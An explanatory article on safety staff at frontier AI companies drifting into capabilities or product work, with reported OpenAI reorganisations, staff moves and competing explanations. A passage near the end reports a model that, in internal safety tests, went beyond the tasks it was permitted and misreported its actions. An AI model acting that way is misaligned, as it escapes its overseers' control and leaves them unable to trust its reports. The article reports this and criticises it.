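# Safety hires at frontier AI companies who move into capabilities or product work

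## What the claim is, and the different changes it covers

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Online writers often call them "labs", a word left over from the years when most of them did little but research. Bilal Chughtai, who was about to join one of their safety teams when he wrote *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, also uses "lab" there, but adds a disclaimer that these are now companies and that profit plays a growing part in their strategy.

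The companies hire safety staff for several reasons. Safety-minded people founded most of these companies, as even Joe Rogero (2025) concedes in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, which advises engineers never to work at one. Some companies have published policies under which they test new models for specific dangers, and they need staff to design those tests and judge the results. Companies that sell chatbots also have a commercial interest in preventing them from abusing customers. Chughtai reports that many more people want safety jobs than the teams can hire, and he describes the career path as well paid, fairly stable and prestigious.

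Safety work aims mainly to reduce harm from AI systems. Capabilities work aims mainly to make models more able, for example by training them at larger scale, changing their architecture or improving how they reason. Product work means building, improving and selling what customers use. These definitions depend on purpose, and a single piece of work can serve several purposes. For example, stopping a model from inventing facts makes it safer, more useful and easier to sell.

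*Safetywashing* (2024) measured part of this overlap. It checked, across dozens of chat models, how closely scores on common safety benchmarks (standard tests) followed general capability and the amount of computing used in training. Many followed closely, so a company could raise those scores simply by training a bigger model on more data. The title refers to presenting work as safety research when it does little for safety in particular. The paper studied tests rather than jobs, but its result means that a better safety score is poor evidence of what the people behind it spent their time on.

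Safety work is also a wide category. In July 2024, Conor Barnes, who runs the job board of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, described three of OpenAI's teams on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, under Raemon's post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024). Alignment Science worked on making AI systems follow human intent even once people can no longer supervise them directly. Preparedness tracked catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Safety Systems did a broader range of work, including attacking the company's own models to find new ways they fail. Barnes wanted people to do much of that work, but saw in this team "an extra risk of safety work blending into product work".

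The term "role creep" covers any change by which someone hired for safety work comes to do mainly capabilities, product or general research work. Writers who raise this worry don't all mean the same thing. Some expect that safety hires will end up on other tasks, while others doubt that the advertised job was a safety job to begin with. Rogero sets aside whether hires are forced to change tasks and objects to "the vast majority of safety work" itself, which he thinks helps the companies keep scaling up their models or gives them an excuse to. If he is right, a safety hire could do exactly the promised job for years and still do harm, so his objection, though serious, is not about role creep.

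### Five changes

| Change | What happens | Who decides | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering during hiring | A person applies for a safety post, and the company offers a different one | The company makes the offer; the applicant can refuse | Almost nothing, unless the applicant talks about it |
| Reassignment | A person moves formally to another post or team | Managers, the person, or both | A new title or team, sometimes an announcement, seldom the reason |
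| Task drift | Daily work changes while title and team stay the same | Manager and employee, through many small choices | Very little; perhaps a change in what the person publishes |
| Team dissolution | The company closes a team or merges it into others, and the members disperse or leave | Senior management | The closing itself, but not always where the members went |
| Change of views | A person comes to think differently about the risks, or about what helps, and picks other work | The person | The move, and whatever account the person gives of it |

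These changes can overlap. A change of views is a reason for moving and reassignment is a way of moving, so a single case may belong in both rows. A dissolution usually forces some reassignments and may also push out people whom nobody asked to leave. Steering differs from the others because the applicant never held the safety post. It is included because it also leaves someone who set out to do safety work doing something else. Neither Rogero nor Chughtai gives an example of steering, so for now it is better to treat it as a possibility than as a reported practice.

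Employees in the same row can also differ in how much choice they have. A senior researcher who asks for a transfer and a junior one who accepts a transfer because refusing looks risky will have the same line on their profile pages. Choice is even harder to judge in cases of drift. Chughtai warns that people who aren't fairly senior should expect to spend most of their effort on an agenda someone else set, so a new hire may have had little say over the work even before it began to change.

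Outsiders can see some of these changes far more easily than others. The closing of a well-known team makes news, but a researcher's shift from four days of safety work a week to one may leave no public trace. Even when a closing is reported, it can be unclear where the team's members went. A few weeks after OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, one commenter defending OpenAI's safety jobs in the LessWrong thread under Raemon's post did not know where in the company some of the researchers had gone. A tally of public moves would therefore miss most task drift, and it would seldom show whether people had wanted to move.

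### Hard cases

A researcher who wants models to do what people intend might develop a method for training them on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that would score well. The company then uses the method to build a chatbot and sells it. Rogero calls the technique a major breakthrough for marketable chatbots, and Raemon thinks, with regret, that the people who worked on it probably brought forward the release of ChatGPT. But the researcher's tasks and purpose are the same as before, and other people have found a new use for the results, so there has been no role creep. If the researcher then spends a year adjusting the chatbot's tone so that customers come back, that is task drift into product work.

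A drawback of defining work by its purpose is that somebody could speed up capabilities throughout a decade in a safety job and never count as having drifted. Anyone who judges jobs by their effects will find this too lenient.

A similar problem arises for an evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Rogero points out that developers can "hill-climb" such evaluations, which means working on a model until its score goes up. If the training team borrows the tests without asking, the evaluator's job hasn't changed. But the training team might start requesting new tests for skills it wants the next model to have, and the evaluator might write them. The evaluator would still have the same title and team and still write tests, but the purpose would now be to help make the next model more capable. This drift would be about as hard to detect from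 outside as any, and perhaps from inside as well.

A safety manager who asks to return to writing code has chosen a formal change of role, so the move is a reassignment. Whether it is also role creep depends on what the code is for. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, reports that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led OpenAI's Preparedness team, announced such a return with the words "I'm back to building". Those words alone could describe work on either safety tools or products.

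Another case is a researcher who moves from one safety topic to another. Under the broad definition of safety work, this is not role creep. But to someone who took the job to prevent a catastrophe, a transfer to keeping a chatbot from swearing may feel like the same loss as a transfer to the product team. Anyone who claims role creep has to specify which harms count, and much of the disagreement online comes from people who have not done so.

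### The exchange of July 2024

Raemon, a moderator of LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, had urged 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI's vacancies. Commenters soon began discussing what happens to people who take those jobs. One of them, Elizabeth, put the likelihood that OpenAI had any "genuine safety role" at about zero. She defined such a role as one in which any qualified person would advance safety faster than capabilities, which is a very high bar. She later said she doubted any position anywhere would meet even a slightly looser definition.

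Buck Shlegeris, one of the leaders of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), asked which of two claims she was making. One was that OpenAI had no research roles aimed at catastrophic misalignment, so people who thought they were taking one would end up on other tasks. The other was that such roles existed, but the research was bad and made the company look good. He found the first claim implausible. OpenAI had recently published a paper on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and another on how people might supervise systems more capable than they are. He counted both as obvious attempts at safety research. People who took roles expecting that kind of work, he wrote, "basically haven't ended up unwillingly shifted" to product work, core capabilities research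 or Safety Systems.

Elizabeth revised her position in reply. She granted that OpenAI might still produce theoretical safety work useful to others. But she expected that many of the people "assigned to safety" would end up doing more capabilities work, since the line between the two is often unclear and employees have many reasons to do what their boss asks.

These two statements can both be true, because Shlegeris was denying imposed reassignment and Elizabeth was predicting task drift. Ten researchers could join a safety team and all have the same title and manager two years later, without anyone having been ordered to leave. Six of them might now spend most of their time making the model more useful because their manager made a series of requests, each with some plausible connection to safety. No one would have been unwillingly shifted to another role, but much of the team's work would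 have changed. In a later comment, Elizabeth came close to drawing this distinction herself, writing that she doubted OpenAI would ever tell a dedicated safety researcher to leave the safety team for direct capabilities work.

They also had different people in mind. Shlegeris meant researchers who joined to work on catastrophic risk. He listed Safety Systems among the places they had not been shifted to, so by his standard a forced move from one safety team to another would count against OpenAI. Elizabeth meant everyone "assigned to safety". He made a claim about the past, while she made a forecast, and neither gave a count. Elizabeth did mention a friend who had worked at OpenAI and was satisfied, after much thought, that the work was good alignment work. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. This is one anonymous, secondhand case, and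 it does not show that the friend's tasks had changed. It does suggest a limit to Shlegeris's kind of evidence, since people who have not noticed the drift will not report it.

Two other comments in the thread came closer to a real disagreement. One commenter would be "shocked" if people hired for the advertised alignment job were pushed into capabilities research they did not want to do, but thought they might well choose it. Another replied that people at OpenAI had reportedly come under a lot of pressure to make their safety work help with products. This second commenter did not expect anyone to be forced onto the team that scales up models, but could imagine pressure to work on output filtering that made the company money and had nothing to do with safety. The account of pressure at OpenAI is also hearsay, but if accurate, it describes unwilling drift, which Shlegeris's sentence about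 shifts between roles does not clearly rule out.

Raemon was about 55% confident that a role OpenAI listed as "safety" had much to do with existential safety (preventing human extinction or something comparably bad), and put perhaps 25% on its producing more existential safety than existential harm. When someone objected that OpenAI has many jobs openly described as addressing near-term harms, Raemon explained that the figure was for posts like the Alignment Science researcher, and would be higher for one billed as superalignment. In the EA Forum version of the discussion, Raemon looked at the advert for that same post and gave 60% to its being closer to a capabilities role with "token lip service to alignment". The estimates from the two discussions do not quite agree, which indicates how rough they are. Raemon was estimating what the job is on the first day, whereas role creep happens when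 a job that began as safety work drifts away from it.

Another commenter made a related point about people who lack the political skill and strategic judgement that such a job demands. The commenter argued that much of what they would do in the original job would either fail to help or add more to OpenAI's capabilities than to safety, so a move to other tasks is not the main danger.

### Chughtai's warning

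Chughtai's essay has the most careful statement of the worry by someone who was willing to take such a job. One of his reasons against taking one is safetywashing, in which the company may use a person's work for publicity even though it does nothing for safety or improves capabilities more than safety. He adds that a job that seems free of this problem today may develop it later. "You might be moved to working on projects which are less good", he writes, and this might be hard to notice, harder to do anything about, and impossible to predict.

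He doesn't specify who initiates the move. People usually notice a formal transfer, so the part about not realising fits task drift much better than reassignment. He was collecting considerations from conversations before he started, so his warning, like Elizabeth's, is a forecast rather than a report of his own experience.

Chughtai treats changes of opinion separately. He thinks working at a frontier company will probably change a person's views on AI safety, perhaps slowly and in ways their present self would not endorse. He sees this as mostly a drawback, but says the new views may be closer to the truth if colleagues inside the company understand the matter better. Someone who left safety work after such a change would call the move a free choice, though a friend who remembered their earlier opinions might not. As a precaution, Chughtai often asks himself whether the work is still good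 for the world, though he admits that having to keep asking might be stressful.

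## Reported cases of people and teams

Elizabeth and Chughtai were predicting what might happen to safety hires. Reporters and former employees have so far described cases mostly from OpenAI and mostly about senior people, and three of these cases involve the same job.

### Three heads of Preparedness

OpenAI set up Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, in 2023. Three people who ran the team have since moved to other work inside the company.

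Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, founded the team. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning, which is capabilities work under the definition used here. The Information reported that leaders told staff he was taking on a "bigger role within the research organization". A person who had seen the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* cited sources who described the change as a removal, but OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work, without specifying how much. Obsolete later quoted a former senior employee who found the move particularly alarming because at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all".

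Mądry's reassignment was probably imposed on him, though CNBC's report includes no comment from him. Outsiders can't check how much of his time the promised safety work took up, so they can't tell whether the change was mostly role creep.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over that month. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare applications of AI. By his account, he had been a manager since 2009, had lost touch with hands-on work, and had not contributed any code for 11 years. Of the three heads, he is the clearest case of someone moving from safety to product work, and the one who most plainly chose to move. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had helped prepare the next version of the company's policy on catastrophic risks and would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity". His move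 is poor evidence that companies push people out of safety work, but it still leaves one fewer person in it.

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at its rival Anthropic, as head of preparedness. When he took the job, he warned of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). By August he no longer held the role. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) confirms the change but gives no reason for it and includes no statement from him. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he stayed at OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build more capable versions of itself.

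In a job advert for research on that subject, OpenAI places the work inside Preparedness and describes the aim as getting ready for the risks, though a researcher could also study the subject in order to bring it about. On this evidence, Scandinaro gave up a management post but stayed in safety work, so his move was a reassignment without role creep.

### What became of the teams

Closing a team affects more people than moving its head does, but reporters usually find out less about where those people went.

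OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, about a year after announcing it, when its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. A person familiar with the decision told CNBC that the company was reassigning some of the members, but the article does not name their new teams. By August, according to Fortune (2024), about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told the magazine that people were "individually giving up". He seems to mean that they quit, so the other 14 or so shouldn't be counted as safety staff who moved into capabilities or product work, although a few may have moved elsewhere in the company.

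OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor resigns* (2024). The team's leader, Miles Brundage, had resigned after more than six years at the company, and other departments absorbed the team. Richard Ngo, a researcher who left OpenAI after the closure, writes in the comments on his essay *What just happened?* (2026) that the closure was the main thing that prompted him to leave, and that he could have stayed "but with much less research freedom". He counts as a departure, but if he had stayed on those terms, no outsider would have noticed that he had less say over his work.

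OpenAI's Mission Alignment team promoted the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, which is safety work only on a broad reading. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had closed the team and transferred its seven employees, while its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. A spokesperson told TechCrunch (*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, 2026) that this was a routine reorganisation and that the members were doing similar work in their new posts. The work may well be similar, but it is hard to give the assurance much weight because the spokesperson could not say which teams the members had joined.

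In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team, and most of the members joined the group that builds its generative AI products, according to press reports at the time. The move alone does not show whether they stopped doing safety work, because people can review a product for harms from inside the group that makes it.

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told safety staff in a memo seen by WIRED that their teams would report to Mia Glaese, who would take the new title of vice president of research and safety. He said the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which put more demands on safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head under Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the second time in under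 two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (ThePrint, 2026) mentions that Glaese was already head of alignment, so she was not new to the subject. Researchers who keep the same tasks under a different manager have not undergone role creep, but whether mergers like this weaken safety work over time is a separate dispute.

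The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its duties, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget apologised for its earlier version and wrote that Scandinaro's move to another post was the only change to the team. Constantin added the denial but kept the original article, reasoning that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed how the duties were divided.

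The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest. In both, several people lead work on separate risks, and neither mentions a new head of Preparedness. They disagree over whether that arrangement still amounts to a team. The arrangement wasn't entirely new, since a spokesperson had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in favour of "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", which would fit the July merger as well as a closure. Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job. It is still unclear what the team's ordinary members now work on, which matters more for role creep than whether the team formally exists.

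| Date | Person or team at OpenAI | What changed | Stated reason | Kind of change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Leaders left; some members went to unnamed teams | None reported | Team dissolution | CNBC |
| July 2024 | Mądry | Head of Preparedness to reasoning research | A "bigger role" in research | Reassignment, probably imposed | The Information, CNBC |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Leader left; other departments absorbed the team | None reported | Team dissolution | Obsolete, CNBC |
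| April 2025 (announced) | Candela | Head of Preparedness to intern on healthcare applications | Wanted hands-on work again | Reassignment, chosen | Obsolete |
| February 2026 (reported) | Mission Alignment | Members went to other teams; leader became chief futurist | Routine reorganisation | Team dissolution | Platformer, TechCrunch |
| July 2026 | All safety teams | New reporting line under research and safety | Faster training and releases | Merger; same work, as far as is known | WIRED |
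| By August 2026 | Scandinaro | Head of Preparedness to research on self-improving AI | None reported | Reassignment within safety work | Engadget, Constantin |
| August 2026 (reported) | Preparedness | Separate leaders for separate risks | Closer integration with research | Disputed dissolution | Constantin, Engadget, Calcalist |

People who left OpenAI need a separate count, because leaving a company is not a move into its capabilities or product work. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several departures from the summer of 2026, including Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The dismissals and the resignation among OpenAI's safety staff in October 2026 also belong in this count. Such departures may still reduce the amount of safety work a company does.

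A count kept inside one company can miss people who change their work and their employer at the same time. John Schulman, who led alignment at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024, then moved to the startup Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's former safety lead, also went there. Obsolete reported both moves but did not specify what either of them would be working on.

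### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The best-known case involving someone from Anthropic is that of Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, who started a safety team at OpenAI. According to his website, he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two forerunners of ChatGPT, as OpenAI's vice president of research. Forum commenters have argued over whether it is misleading to call him a former safety lead without mentioning that work.

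Anthropic's founders remember Amodei's safety and general research jobs as one, although the titles alone suggest a move from the first to the second, apparently by choice. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the founders, one recalls that "the scaling work was done as part of the safety team", because they thought that forecasting AI trends would get people to take them, and safety, seriously. The founders also give a more technical reason, which is that they wanted to train language models on human feedback and the existing models were not capable enough for that to work.

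Ngo is less charitable. He accepts that Amodei defended the scaling largely as a help to alignment research, but understands that Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China. He writes that little distinguishes the early papers on human feedback from what "a prescient capabilities-maximizer would have been doing". If role creep depends on the purpose of the work, whether this case counts depends on what Amodei and his colleagues were trying to achieve. Much of the evidence about that comes from their own recollections, so the episode is better evidence that the definition is hard to apply than that anyone drifted into capabilities work.

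Ngo, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, describes other projects of this sort. In 2021 Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. He argued that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and this was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment. Ngo believes ChatGPT later inherited much of the code. Geoffrey Irving, who had done similar research at OpenAI, began DeepMind's first large language model with a colleague in 2020. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. The Sparrow paper presented the chatbot as alignment research, and Ngo considers it important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main line of models.

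The researchers in these accounts joined projects that they or their colleagues could describe as safety work, and those projects led to products. None of the accounts describes anyone being forced to change jobs. Ngo is arguing that the line between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning, and he relies partly on memory. But he names people and projects, which most forum warnings don't.

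A commenter who leads an Anthropic team on scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check) agreed with Ngo that many of his examples seemed right, but objected that he assumed the safety benefits were close to zero. The commenter also admits to publishing less than before, for several reasons. One is that some of the work also makes models more commercially valuable, so publishing it would mean a fight with colleagues who care more about the commercial race. Publishing less makes drift harder to spot from outside, though it does not amount to drift and the commenter does not call it that.

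Of the claims about Google DeepMind, the one that best fits the warning has the weakest support. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen, 2024) repeats, in a footnote, a rumour that Google managers were forcing DeepMind safety researchers to spend some of their hours getting Gemini ready for launch. Remmelt Ellen says he cannot confirm it. When a reader asked for the source, he replied that he had heard it from someone who had heard it from another person with connections at DeepMind, and he asked anyone who knew safety researchers there to check. If true, the rumour would be a plain example of imposed task drift, because the researchers kept their posts but had to spend part of their week on a product. Because the account is so indirect, it justifies little more than asking DeepMind researchers about it.

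### The missing denominator

None of these reports gives the share of safety hires who later move to other work. Fortune's figures come closest because they start from a known group of about 30 people, but they mainly track who left.

The same news coverage could appear whether moves from safety into product or capabilities work are common or rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that reporters have identified ten safety hires who made such a move over five years. The known moves would be one in five if the companies made 50 safety hires in that time, which would make moving a serious possibility for anyone considering such a job, but only one in a hundred if they made 1,000.

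The ten are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose all of them were among 40 senior people in the 1,000 hires, and nobody has looked into the other 960. A quarter of the senior staff moved, but a junior applicant can learn very little from that. The true figure for the whole group could be one in a hundred if none of the others moved, or one in ten if 90 of them drifted into product work without any announcement. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is a small real example of the problem, since only its leader's new post became public.

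A company could settle much of this from its staff records by counting the people it hired into safety jobs in a given year and checking what jobs they hold now. This would not show how far their tasks had drifted.

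## Why it happens, according to the competing explanations

Outsiders don't have the companies' staff records, so writers who try to explain why safety hires move into capabilities or product work reason from incentives and from what a few insiders have written. They offer five main explanations: methods that serve both safety and products, pay, changes of view, reorganisation, and a preference for other work. More than one can apply to the same person, but they differ in whom they would affect, when, and whether outsiders would notice.

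### Technical overlap

Suppose a product team adopts a method that safety researchers developed, as in the earlier case of human feedback, and soon needs it to work better. The researchers who invented it are best able to improve it, so the team asks them for help. Each request is reasonable, but after a year of them the researchers may be working mainly on the product, even though no manager decided to move them.

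Rogero argues for the first half of this chain. He thinks developers often put work on understanding and controlling models, such as training on human feedback, straight into the next release. Richard Ngo cites a result in *What just happened?* that suggests how valuable that method was. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but human raters preferred its answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on example answers instead.

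Ngo reports an objection from Beth Barnes that the comparison probably makes InstructGPT look better than it is, because OpenAI had trained it to satisfy raters. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, believes ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if the company had simply trained it on good sample conversations. If he is right, product teams needed this piece of safety research less than Rogero suggests.

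Rogero's other examples are scalable oversight and tests for dangerous capabilities. He objects that scalable oversight relies on building AI systems at least as good as human researchers before anyone has solved alignment. Ngo has a more commercial worry, that the next major limit on capabilities may be how well companies can grade hard-to-check tasks. A company that can grade answers can train a model to give better ones, so a researcher who learns to catch a model's mistakes in long legal arguments can also train a better legal assistant. Companies can likewise use tests for dangerous capabilities to improve their models, by hill-climbing on the scores.

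Rogero objects to ordinary safety work itself rather than to forced moves, so his argument doesn't fully explain role creep. Part of the missing explanation is his claim that the companies strongly select against research that doesn't support their push towards self-improving AI. If managers give computing time and new colleagues first to the safety projects that help products, staff have a good reason to join those projects.

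The head of an Anthropic scalable oversight team, replying to Ngo, considers it basically inevitable that progress on alignment will make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. On this view, a researcher whose work improves the product may be doing the job they were hired for. This is a good answer to anyone who counts every commercial benefit as drift, but it doesn't cover a researcher who has stopped choosing problems by how much harm solving them would prevent, and an outsider couldn't tell the two researchers apart.

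Ngo quotes Geoffrey Irving, who left DeepMind for the UK government's AI safety institute. Irving thought that in many cases the benefits of safety work inside the companies outweighed the risk from speeding up AI, but he found these arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

If the main cause is that safety work overlaps with capabilities and product work, these moves should be common among people who work on human feedback, oversight and evaluations, and rare among those who do abstract theory.

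### Pay, equity and standing

Frontier companies pay technical staff extremely well, partly in shares or share options that usually vest, meaning employees earn them in stages. People call this arrangement "golden handcuffs" because employees who resign give up whatever hasn't vested. For example, a researcher might have a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years. If a manager asks this person to move to a product team after 18 months, resigning would mean giving up $1.25 million.

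Chughtai warns that vesting schedules may keep people at a company longer than they would like. He also worries about vested equity. Google and Meta shares trade publicly, but when he wrote, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could rarely sell their shares, so they still had a stake in the company's success after leaving. A stock market listing would narrow that difference. Carlsmith (2025) published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* before starting work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In it, he admits that equity could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He adds that other AI-related investments, some of which he already held, can have a similar effect.

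OpenAI once had more financial leverage over departing employees. In a passage quoted on Willison's blog, the journalist Kelsey Piper described an exit agreement that barred former employees from criticising the company for life. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. According to Chughtai, OpenAI used financial pressure to secure such promises before May 2024. The agreement restricted what people said rather than what they worked on, but it would have made resigning in protest over a change of role much more expensive.

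A researcher's standing within the company may matter as much as money. Rogero writes that the safety-focused people who remain at OpenAI have "a tight budget of professional capital" and must spend it carefully to keep their positions. A researcher who expects to argue against a risky release later may not want to use up goodwill now by refusing to help with a product. Enough of these small concessions could move the researcher into product work.

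Pay explains why people stay better than it explains why their work changes. A safety researcher owns the same kind of shares as the engineer who builds the chatbot, and those shares gain value whichever job the researcher does. Pay can cause role creep only if refusing a move puts the researcher's job at risk or the new post pays more. High pay can also make people more independent, since savings allow them to take riskier paths later, as Chughtai points out. Pay evidently didn't keep everyone at OpenAI, where nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024, according to Fortune.

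### Changed views

Colleagues can change a person's work by changing what they believe. Chughtai expects people's views to move roughly towards the median of what they read and hear every day, unless they are very sure of themselves and very good at arguing. He thinks the typical employee of a frontier company may be less frightened of future systems than a newcomer from the AI safety community, and more confident that the company will build them safely. A newcomer may also defer too much to senior colleagues.

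Once the danger seems smaller, capabilities work seems less objectionable and can even come to look like safety work. One argument Chughtai lists for joining is that a responsible company might do more good if it were more powerful, although he warns that this can't be true of every company at once. Someone who believes this about their own employer has a reason to move to the team that improves its models, and would sincerely describe the move as a contribution to safety.

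Rogero cites Ngo as someone who noticed OpenAI's distorting effect first-hand, and Ngo's *What just happened?* gives examples from his own thinking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to argue that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer by reducing a "compute overhang", a stock of hardware that could allow a sudden jump in ability later. Ngo recalls "flinching away" from the possibility that he could no longer take such claims at face value. He only really stopped believing them when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to that stock. Ngo also reread an old forum post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

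The downvote is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on Ngo's memory of what he used to think. But he doesn't say he moved into capabilities work as a result, so his story supports only the claim that a company can distort people's judgement. It doesn't show how often this leads them to move to a different job.

A commenter on Ngo's essay, from a Prague research group, links changed views to pay. In this commenter's experience, people's beliefs shift until the rewarding option seems acceptable or even helpful, and people seldom knowingly decide to take money for something harmful. The commenter adds that intelligence doesn't protect against this, because clever people produce cleverer justifications.

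Chughtai acknowledges that a change of mind can also be a correction. Carlsmith says that AI companies may be echo chambers and that people in general are "quite epistemically permeable", but he won't rule out learning something that brings his views closer to those of his new colleagues. He doesn't see a strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions in advance.

Ngo became far more critical of the companies after leaving, and Elizabeth's anonymous friend was aghast a few months after quitting. These cases don't settle the matter, because leaving also changes whom a person talks to. If people drift towards the median view around them, a former employee will drift back towards the views of worried friends outside, whichever side is right.

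Another commenter, under Chughtai's post, thinks that colleagues will definitely change a newcomer's beliefs, but that the newcomer will also make the company a little more worried about catastrophe, and that the net effect will probably be positive. The commenter's one major exception is people whose attention shifts from existential risk to mundane safety, which still counts as safety work under the broad definition.

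### Commercial pressure and reorganisation

A company in a hurry to release models may decide that a separate safety team slows it down, and merge the team into a larger research or product group. The staff then report to a manager with release dates to meet. Some of their old jobs have disappeared, and most of the vacancies are probably in the parts of the company that are growing. They take new jobs because they need them, whatever they think of the work. OpenAI's closures and mergers since 2024 have put dozens of people through at least part of this process, though it is mostly unclear whether they ended up in capabilities or product work.

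Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a less innocent process. Idealistic employees run into obstacles and speak out, and the company then reorganises their team "out of existence" while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The newsletter gives Meta as an example, and Google's AI ethics team as a slightly different version. If reorganisations are a reaction to dissent, team closures should tend to follow public criticism, rather than come before big releases as they would tend to if the cause were ordinary commercial hurry.

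The companies reply that safety staff do more good working within model development than on a separate team. Greg Brockman made this case for OpenAI in August 2026 when he called for deeper integration. The argument has some merit, because a separate team that receives a nearly finished model can object to it but can't easily change how the company trained it. Chughtai makes a similar argument for working inside a company. An outside researcher has to hope that the right people read a paper and act on it, while an insider has managers whose job is to persuade those people, though he adds that this doesn't always work.

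A safety lead who reports to the head of research is less independent, because the lead must sometimes tell that person to delay the research group's own model while relying on them for staff and computing time. It may also be hard to find anyone whose job is to say no if everyone is responsible for safety.

OpenAI provided a test within three months of its July 2026 merger. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). Saachi Jain, who had taken over safety in the merger, said the model did worse than its predecessor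 on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) explains that one tested whether the model stayed within the tasks it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions properly.

The decision is strong evidence against the claim that merged safety teams can't stop anything, but weaker evidence against the milder claim that they lose some independence, because the faults were also bad for business. Few customers want a coding assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did. A harder test of independence would be a model that customers loved and only the safety staff considered dangerous.

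The episode is also weak evidence about role creep, because a company's willingness to hold back a model doesn't show whether its safety researchers still do safety research. The researchers who repair a model like Astra make it both safer and fit to sell, so a merged team could be effective and still spend most of its time getting products ready.

Commercial pressure doesn't affect everyone equally. A commenter on Chughtai's post reports having had "a shocking amount of research freedom" inside a company, and says that a paper on scaling up sparse autoencoders, the interpretability technique Shlegeris had mentioned, would not have happened without it. The commenter also calls this a sample of one and quite unrepresentative of the average experience. The account suggests that a safety researcher can have such freedom at a frontier company, but that a new hire shouldn't count on it.

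### Personal preference

Some people want to do something else. They may be bored or tired of managing, or they may have taken the safety job because it was available. A large company has other interesting work, and transferring internally is far easier than getting a new job elsewhere. The LessWrong commenter who would have been shocked by forced moves thought voluntary ones quite likely. Candela's return to hands-on work is the clearest reported example.

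A safety hire may be open to other roles from the start. Before his first day at Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that if the work on Claude's character was a poor fit, there was "a ton of other work" there that might interest him. He meant work that could help the arrival of advanced AI go well, but someone less careful could say the same about any job at the company.

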